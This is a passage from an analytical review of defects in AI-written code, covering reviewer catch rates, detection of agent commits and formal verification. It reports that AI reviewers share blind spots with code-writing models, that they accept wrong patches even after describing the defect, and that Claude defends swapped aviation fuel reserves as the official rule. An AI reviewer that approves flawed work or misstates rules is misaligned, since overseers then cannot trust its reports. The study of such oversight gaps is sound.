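Improta and colleagues also checked whether warnings were more common in predictable code. In human Python, functions with a less predictable structure had slightly more warnings (a correlation of 0.06, after allowing for length). In code from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen, such functions had fewer warnings (correlations of −0.18 and −0.14). This only partly resembles Spinellis's suggestion that a model's errors are hard to spot in ordinary-looking code, because the extra warnings came largely from unused arguments and empty class definitions, which are easy to see.

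### Defects that analysers don't count

Other researchers have looked for bugs by running the code or reading it. One survey covers 126 studies of bugs in AI-written code published up to June 2026, excluding studies that focus on security. Functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, appear in 83 percent of the studies, and errors of logic or meaning are the most commonly reported kind. Syntax errors appear in 48 percent.

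These are shares of studies, not of bugs. A study that found a thousand syntax errors and one logic error would count once under each heading. The survey therefore shows that models make logic errors, but not whether logic errors are a larger share of models' mistakes than of people's. It also mostly covers older systems. OpenAI's GPT models appear in 85 percent of the studies and Anthropic's Claude models in fewer than 10 percent.

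According to the survey, most kinds of bug in AI-written code also occur in human code. The main possible exception is hallucination, in which a model calls a function or library that doesn't exist. A model is unlikely to have learned this from defects that survived in its training data, because such a call normally fails the first time anybody compiles or runs it. For the same reason, a project's tests would probably catch it early.

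The survey also describes a questionnaire that asked 34 software practitioners and researchers about bugs in model-written code. They considered most kinds easy to identify, but found misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases hard to diagnose. The survey describes these three as more like human developers' errors. This fits the idea that models share people's blind spots. But the respondents were recalling how hard it was to work out what had gone wrong, which is a different task from noticing a defect in code that seems to work.

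A direct comparison would need a large collection of unintentional errors known to come from AI. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) considered collecting these infeasible at scale because records of who or what wrote the code are too poor. They instead asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b to insert 8,808 bugs into existing programs. Those bugs are useful for testing repair tools, but the models wrote them deliberately, so they don't show which errors models make by accident.

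### Drafts and published code

The analyser studies also compared unrevised model output with human functions from public projects, many of them popular, where reviewers and users may have removed defects for years.

This probably makes AI code look worse by number of defects, but its effect on the mix of defects is less obvious. The first two rows of the next table come from the worked example of a maintained project, and the rest show two invented models trained on such code.

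| Source of the code | Subtle share of defects |
|---|---|
| Human drafts | 9% |
| Human code in the snapshot | 78% |
| Model that learned the snapshot's mix exactly | 78% |
| Model that learned part of the skew | 50% |

Both models write a far larger share of subtle defects than a human programmer does at the same stage, so the selection hypothesis is true of both. If researchers instead compared each model with the snapshot, the first model's defects would look exactly like human ones. The second model's would look unusually easy to notice, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the hypothesis is false.

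A comparison with published code can therefore hide the effect completely or even reverse it. The surplus of obvious slips in the models' Python and Java might mean that models make unusually noticeable errors, or only that somebody had already cleaned up the human code. Nobody recorded how much review the human functions had received, so there is no way to correct for this.

A better baseline is the first version of a pull request that a person submitted, before any comments or automated checks. Researchers could give a model the same task and the same access to the project. Programmers fix some errors before they submit, and so do AI agents that run tests, so the comparison would be fair as long as both stop at the same point.

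### Telling AI-written changes apart

Studies of real projects avoid some of these problems because the AI-written code has passed the same kind of review as the human code and has then been used. But these studies first have to establish which code was written by AI and which by people.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. Some agents commit under their own account, some leave a note in the commit message, and some leave almost no trace. In a collection that ran to late 2025, they found 850,157 commits involving Anthropic's Claude Code. A search for the agent's own account would have found only 28,154, or 3.3 percent. In the 92,276 projects with a configuration file for GitHub Copilot, fewer than 0.5 percent of commits showed any sign of it.

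A study that treats every unmarked change as human will have AI-written code in its human group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose AI-written changes need fixes twice as often as human ones, and 30 percent of the supposedly human changes come from AI. The measured ratio would be 2/1.3, or about 1.5.

How a study detects agents also affects which ones it covers. Khosravani and Mockus found that AIDev, a large dataset of pull requests by agents, misses 79 percent of the projects where their own commit search found Claude Code. Their search misses nearly all users of OpenAI's Codex agent. Agents that open pull requests appear to mostly build features, while those that show up in commits appear to mostly do maintenance. If new features attract more fixes than maintenance does, a difference in fixes between two agents could come from the kind of work they do.

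### Fixes and survival after merging

*Will It Survive? (2026)* followed 648,959 lines that AI agents and people had added to 215 open-source repositories, using authorship data from AIDev, and compared agent and human code within each repository. With each pull request weighted equally, agent code had a 17 percent lower rate of later changes than human code (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 25 percent). The reasons for the changes were similar in both groups.

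Other studies got different results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes two of them. In one, human-written lines consistently outlasted those of every agent. In the other, by Xia and Miller, agent code lasted about as long as human code but received defect fixes at a 49 percent higher rate. To find out why the results differ, Rahman and colleagues reanalysed the code from the 215 repositories in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests.

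For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, nearly every analysis suggested that their code survives longer than human code. The results for Devin, an agent that works more independently, depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across repositories and treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines in the same project. Once the researchers allowed for that, only 3 of the 22 still found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

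The higher rate of defect fixes is the most important result here, but it was also fragile. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified fixes. Keyword searches of commit messages agreed poorly with human judgement (0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while language models that classified the commits scored about 0.7.

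*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development? (2026)* counted defects more directly by tracing bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty lines. Human pull requests were slightly more likely than agents' to contain such a change. The agents' rate also fell from one quarter to the next. The agents may have improved, but people had also had less time to find bugs in the newer changes, which would produce the same decline.

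*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review (2026)* has the most careful control for who did the work. Using data from a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI, it compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same person in the same month, allowing for size. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which defects shouldn't cause. The remaining difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance. People who used AI were busier in general, with no sign that they spent a larger share of their time on repairs. The study could not check whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change.

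None of these studies controls for task difficulty. Comparing changes within a project or by one author removes some differences, but people choose which tasks to give an agent. If they keep the hard ones for themselves, the agents' code will need fewer fixes even if the agents are worse programmers.

### Why early results can mislead

Timing would be a problem even in a perfectly controlled study, because subtle defects take longer to find. Suppose a project merges 100 defects written by people, 18 of them subtle, and 100 written by a model, 50 of them subtle. Also suppose, as in the worked example, that noticeable defects last three months on average and subtle ones four years.

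| Time since merge | Human defects fixed | Model's defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 68 | 46 |
| 2 years | 89 | 70 |
| 5 years | 95 | 86 |

The model's code and the human code start with the same number of defects. After five months, 54 of the model's defects are still in the project, compared with 32 of the human ones. The model's code has therefore needed a third fewer fixes, which a researcher could mistake for a sign of better code.

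Long survival and few early fixes could therefore mean that the agents write good code, that the selection hypothesis is true, or that nobody uses the code. The records are still too short to distinguish between these explanations. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, the first commits by Copilot's coding agent date from November 2024 and the first by Claude Code from March 2025, while the Linux kernel bugs that Qu collected took 2.1 years on average to fix.

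The pattern of fixes over time would distinguish this hypothesis from others. In the example, of the defects fixed within five years, 28 percent of the human ones and 47 percent of the model's are fixed after the first five months. Researchers could look for such a difference in repositories like the 215 that Rahman and colleagues studied, once the code is old enough. They would need to do so before AI audits become routine, or adjust for the audits, because a tool that finds subtle defects within weeks would remove the delay they are trying to measure.

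## What this means for human review of AI-written software

A shift towards subtle defects lowers the share of defects that reviewers catch. The worked example of a maintained project uses invented numbers to illustrate how large the drop could be. Its developers write 200 noticeable defects for every 20 subtle ones, and a snapshot of its code contains 20 noticeable defects and 72 subtle ones. Its reviewers catch 60 percent of the noticeable defects and 10 percent of the subtle ones.

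### How the mix changes the catch rate

| Who wrote the code | Noticeable | Subtle | Caught | Catch rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 200 | 20 | 122 | 55% | 98 |
| A model that copies the snapshot's mix | 20 | 72 | 19 | 21% | 73 |

Reviewers miss 79 percent of this model's defects, compared with 45 percent of the defects people write. Fewer defects would still get past review if the model wrote fewer than about 124 for every 220 that people write, or 56 percent as many. The model in the table writes 92, so the project ends up with fewer undetected defects.

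These reviewers catch a fraction 0.6 − 0.5*s* of defects, where *s* is the share that are subtle. If half of a model's defects were subtle, reviewers would catch 35 percent of all its defects, and the model would have to write 69 percent as many defects as humans do for the same number to get past review.

Counting escapes gives a defect that lasts four years the same weight as one that lasts three months. If the standard is instead the number of defects in the code at any time, the model has to do much better. With the snapshot's mix, its code would hold more defects than human code if it wrote more than about 32 a year, 15 percent of the human number. That standard is probably too strict for ordinary bugs, many of which last for years because they rarely cause trouble. It makes more sense for vulnerabilities, which an attacker can trigger on purpose.

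### What happens when people review AI-written code

Developers tend to believe that AI-written defects are hard to see. In interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 of 20 developers mentioned subtle bugs that are hard to spot by simple inspection, although 8 thought that many AI faults resemble human ones. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), all but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only a quarter said they read every line thoroughly before running it, and those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs. Neither study reports how many developers had accepted a subtle bug from a colleague, though most programmers probably have.

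In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how people review it. Thirty-two practitioners reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, and each passage had the label for only some participants. Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60 percent longer. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change.

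At least in the laboratory, believing that an AI had written the code did not lead these reviewers to approve it without careful review. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether the reviewers found them.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), 917 students in an introductory course asked a small OpenAI model to write C programs. Whenever a program passed the hidden tests, the system replaced it with a version containing a planted bug. The students then saw which tests had failed, so the study measured how well they repaired bugs, not whether they would have noticed them. They were more likely to fix planted bugs directly in the code, and to succeed on the next try, than they were with the model's own mistakes. Planted bugs may therefore be easier to fix than natural AI errors, which in this study often came from a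 misunderstood request.

People do miss errors in AI-written code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues in which AI reviewers caught more bugs in model-written code than unaided people did. The AI reviewers also found errors in training examples that had previously been rated flawless. However, the experiment compared kinds of reviewer, so it doesn't show whether people miss more errors in AI-written code than in human-written code. METR's study of maintainers included both kinds of code, but nobody counted the defects the maintainers missed.

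*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment to count the defects developers find in agent-written changes. Some reviewers would see only the change, while others would also see the prompt, a short explanation or the agent's full session record. The experiment should produce catch rates for AI-written code, but it includes no human-written changes for comparison.

### Relying on an AI reviewer's suggestions

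The catch rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the mix of defects. Reviewers increasingly start from an AI tool's comments, which may affect where they look. They also have more changes to review, which affects how long they spend on each one.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied how an automated tool's comments influence reviewers. They planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. A third of the reviews started with no prior comments, and a third started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. The rest started from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers passed off as an automated review.

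The median review found half of the planted problems both with and without ChatGPT's review, even though ChatGPT had already pointed out 42 percent of them on average. If developers had searched as hard as they did without help, and ChatGPT's finds had been unrelated to theirs, the combined figure should have been about 71 percent. Either ChatGPT found mostly what they would have found anyway, or they searched less, and their comments suggest that they searched less. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines between them, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371 and mostly stayed with the places it had marked. In one program, ChatGPT overlooked a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of 16.

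The experiment was small enough that ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a problem without the researchers detecting the effect. Most of the planted problems concerned structure or documentation rather than wrong behaviour, and the programs were not AI-written. Current AI reviewers are also much better. Developers who received the complete list usually kept all of it, so relying on a tool does no harm when the tool is right. The danger is that people may stop looking for the defects it misses. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would assume the bot had already reported anything wrong.

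Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. Experiments with other AI decision aids support this. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), making people work on a task before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance but takes more effort.

### More changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 after the company set a target of doubling them with AI. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

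The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the total number grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to 65, while the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99.

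This decline in review affected human-written code too. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received slightly more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline at 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI and to 46 percent for other changes.

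The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14 percent. But in 40 percent of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5 percent for human changes. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

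The next table applies the company's two coverage figures to the invented mixes. It assumes that unreviewed changes contain as many defects as reviewed ones and, generously, that reviewers who approve a change without comment have read all of it.

| Share of changes reviewed | Catch rate, human mix | Catch rate, snapshot mix |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 21% |
| 89% | 49% | 19% |
| 68% | 38% | 14% |

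Lower coverage reduces both catch rates by the same proportion, so in a study comparing old human code with new AI-written code, a workload effect could easily look like a difference in defects. When coverage falls from 89 to 68 percent, review catches about 12 fewer of every 100 defects in the human mix, but only 4 fewer in the snapshot mix. If the selection hypothesis is right, skipping a review does less harm for AI-written code than for human code, because the review would have caught fewer defects.

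### Why reverts don't settle the question

At the company with 802 developers, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) did not become a larger share of pull requests as output doubled. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is reasonable evidence against a large increase in obvious, serious defects.

The early revert rate is a poor measure of subtle defects. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. With the discovery rates in the worked example, people would find about 14 of every 100 noticeable defects within two weeks of merging, but only 1 of every 100 subtle ones, so a shift towards subtle defects would make early reverts rarer.

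The company's figure also depends on the total number of pull requests, because it is the share of them that are reverts. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the share could fall even as the number of reverts went up. They acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects and incidents. Studies that trace later bug fixes to AI-written changes, such as *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, have a similar limitation, because they count only bugs that somebody has found.

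*AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which covers the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, reports that AI-introduced defects last longer where review is shallow. This may be because careful reviewers catch some of them early, but projects with shallow review may also test less.

### Do AI reviewers share the writers' blind spots?

AI tools reviewed 84 percent of that company's pull requests by the end, a larger share than people reviewed. The tools can make up for missing human attention only if they detect errors that the AI author did not.

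Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions with one planted bug each. Five of the functions had textbook boundary errors, such as a wrong stopping condition in a binary search. Claude reviewed each function five times and found the error every time.

Claude did less well on five bugs that break the conventions of a particular field. It found three of them in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five, but it never found the fifth. That bug was in a function that estimated an interest rate between two known ones by drawing a straight line, where bond markets use a logarithmic formula. In all five runs, Claude raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

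Zietsman then gave five more functions of this kind to four AI tools, two based on Anthropic models and the others on OpenAI and Google models. All four found an electricity billing error every time, but none ever found a violation of a rule about which medical codes can serve as the main diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and for piston aircraft. Google's Gemini detected the swap in all five runs, while Claude's responses defended the swapped figures as the official rule in all five.

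If the four tools missed bugs independently, at the rates seen in this experiment, all four would miss a given bug about 2 percent of the time. They all missed one of the five bugs, which would happen by chance in about one such experiment in nine, so the result is only weak evidence that the tools tend to miss the same bugs. Zietsman also chose the functions to support an argument that AI review is circular without a separate specification, and Claude itself proposed the experimental design. A human programmer with no aviation training would probably miss the fuel reserves too, because the bugs test knowledge of obscure rules rather than whether a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

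In their November 2026 study, Shen and colleagues tested Claude reviewers on 55 wrong patches in which AI agents had made accidental errors that a benchmark's tests missed. The reviewers accepted between 45 and 78 percent of the patches, depending on the model and its effort setting. Two of the three authors belong to Trust My Bot, whose software puts every change through an AI review. They have an interest in such reviews looking useful, but they conclude that no setting they tried is a strong gate against wrong patches.

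The same data also show that a second Claude model added less than an independent reviewer would have, because the two models often accepted the same wrong patches. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27. If their judgements had been unrelated, both would have rejected about 14 patches and both would have accepted about 13. Instead, both rejected 22 and both accepted 21.

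Some of this agreement may come from the 32 patches that may have been correct under the terms of the original issue. Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the other 23. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had noticed and described the defect.

Remembering the project's official fix didn't help Opus reject wrong patches. At high effort, it accepted 57 percent of them when it could reproduce the fix from memory, and 31 percent when it could reproduce only part of it. It may have compared the patch with the fix it remembered instead of checking what the code did, but the issues with well-remembered fixes may also have been harder to review.

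*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 1,000 bugs from 98 public projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and people found the other half only after merging. The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those that surfaced later. All ten models did worse on the bugs that surfaced later.

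AI reviewers therefore seem to have trouble with some of the same bugs as people, although the two sets of changes may have differed in other ways. They found bugs visible in the changed lines more easily than bugs that required knowledge of other files. The best AI reviewer found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which makes it a useful addition to human review. But the test includes only bugs that people eventually noticed, and it doesn't separate AI-written changes from human ones.

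None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model reviewing its own work. To isolate it, an experiment would need to have each model review accidental errors of similar difficulty that it, other models and people had made.

### Checks that don't depend on a reader

A computer may easily find a defect that everyone who reads the code misses. It can test the program against an independent specification, which is a statement of what the program should do, written by someone who is not working from the code. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs and checks for failures. Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof that the program has a certain property for every input the proof covers.

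The table shows how these checks would handle some of the defects described so far. The last column assumes a proof that a sequential program never reads outside its data.

| Defect | Tests from a specification | Fuzzing for crashes | Proof of safe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash at the end of a list | Found if a test searches for a large missing number | Found quickly | Found |
| Midpoint overflow | Found only with a list of about a billion elements | Probably missed | Found if the proof covers lists that long |
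| Missing cent in a split bill | Found if the bill doesn't divide evenly | Missed | Missed |
| Negative days of holiday | Found if the specification forbids them | Missed | Missed |
| Swapped fuel reserves | Found if an expert supplies the rule | Missed | Missed |
| Race condition | Usually missed | Sometimes found | Outside the proof |

Fuzzing misses the lost cent because the program doesn't crash, but it can catch the error if the test also checks that the shares sum to the bill. The tester doesn't have to suspect a problem with remainders to add this check. If three people split a random whole number of cents, the faulty function gets the sum right one time in three, so a test of ten random bills would miss the error only about once in 59,000 runs.

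Zietsman's specifications caught all 15 planted bugs, but each targeted a bug whose location was already known. Someone writing a specification for a real project has to anticipate errors that nobody has seen yet. If the same model writes both the program and the specification from the same request, it may leave the same case out of both.

AI can also write better tests without a person judging them. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, introduced small faults into four programs and had a model write tests. A second model then wrote tests aimed at the faults the first set had missed, and caught 78 percent of those faults (95 percent interval, 59 to 94 percent). A test counts as successful if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. But if the original program already contains an error, such a test can fail when someone corrects it.

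Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude found bugs and had to fix them before the proof would work. Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from such results, but a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it.

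The checker can't determine whether the proven property is the one users need. One of the proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error, but the programs could still compute a wrong answer. The proof covers only single-threaded programs, so it doesn't address races between threads, and it covers inputs only up to a set size. A proof about binary search with a limit of a million elements, for example, would not cover the midpoint overflow. Bentley's proof of his binary search also missed the overflow, because it didn't account for the largest number a computer's integer can hold.

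Even limited checks of this kind could help more than another reviewer. The next table starts with one reviewer and adds either a second who is equally able or an automatic check that finds half the defects of each kind.

| Checks | Human defects missed, of 220 | Snapshot-mix defects missed, of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 98 | 73 |
| Two reviewers | 48 | 62 |
| One reviewer and the automatic check | 49 | 36 |

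For human-written code, adding a second reviewer and adding an automatic check are about equally useful. For the snapshot mix, the second reviewer removes about 15 percent of the remaining defects and the automatic check removes half. Real checks will not find both kinds of defect equally often, but they are useful as long as they miss different defects than people do. Reviewers could then spend more of their time on the specification, which is often shorter than the code and is where a missing rule would do the most damage.

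### Measuring the catch rate

Planting defects is the most direct way to measure what reviewers miss. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, offers a template. It uses 30 pull requests to real open-source projects, 25 with planted defects of several classes and 5 without any. Each defect had a mechanical rule for recognising it before the pull request was opened, which prevents generous scoring afterwards. Researchers testing human reviewers could likewise decide in advance which comments count as catching a defect.

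To separate the effect of defect type from the effect of authorship, researchers would plant noticeable and subtle defects in both human-written and AI-written changes, then assign the changes to reviewers at random. Measuring a catch rate near 10 percent to within 5 percentage points requires about 140 reviewed defects, and measuring one near 60 percent requires about 370. Covering both types of defect in both human-written and AI-written changes would therefore require about 1,000 reviewed defects. In a working project, someone would also have to remove every planted defect before the changes were merged.

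Planting defects in code can show how often reviewers catch each type, but not how often an author naturally produces each type. The students also handled planted bugs more easily than the model's own mistakes, so planted defects can be poor substitutes for real ones. To find out which defects authors actually produce, a separate team could later audit merged changes, recording who or what wrote each change and whether anyone had reviewed it.

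Researchers have already built pieces of such an audit. Yang and colleagues traced later fixes back to the pull requests that had introduced the bugs. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and found that 37 were real and detectable from the available code. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), a security engineer confirms each vulnerability.

An audit will miss defects too, but planting known defects for the auditors to find shows roughly how many. Suppose reviewers caught 10 subtle defects in a set of changes and an audit later found another 40. The reviewers' catch rate appears to be 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. But if the auditors found only half of the subtle defects planted for them, the reviewers probably missed about 80, and their catch rate is closer to 10 out of 90, or 11 percent.

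It takes less work to have two people review the same changes and estimate the total number of defects from how much their findings overlap. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. The method works only if all defects are about equally easy to find. In the human mix, two reviewers would each catch 122 defects, 72 of them in common, which gives an estimate of 206, close to the true 220. In the snapshot mix, which is the case the selection hypothesis predicts, they would each catch about 19, with 8 in common, which gives an estimate of about 47, roughly half the true 92.

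AI auditors could overlook the same mistakes as the models that wrote the code. An audit would then find too few of the defects in AI-written changes and overstate how well reviewers catch them. The defects planted to test the auditors should therefore include accidental errors that the same models made and that people or tests have confirmed.
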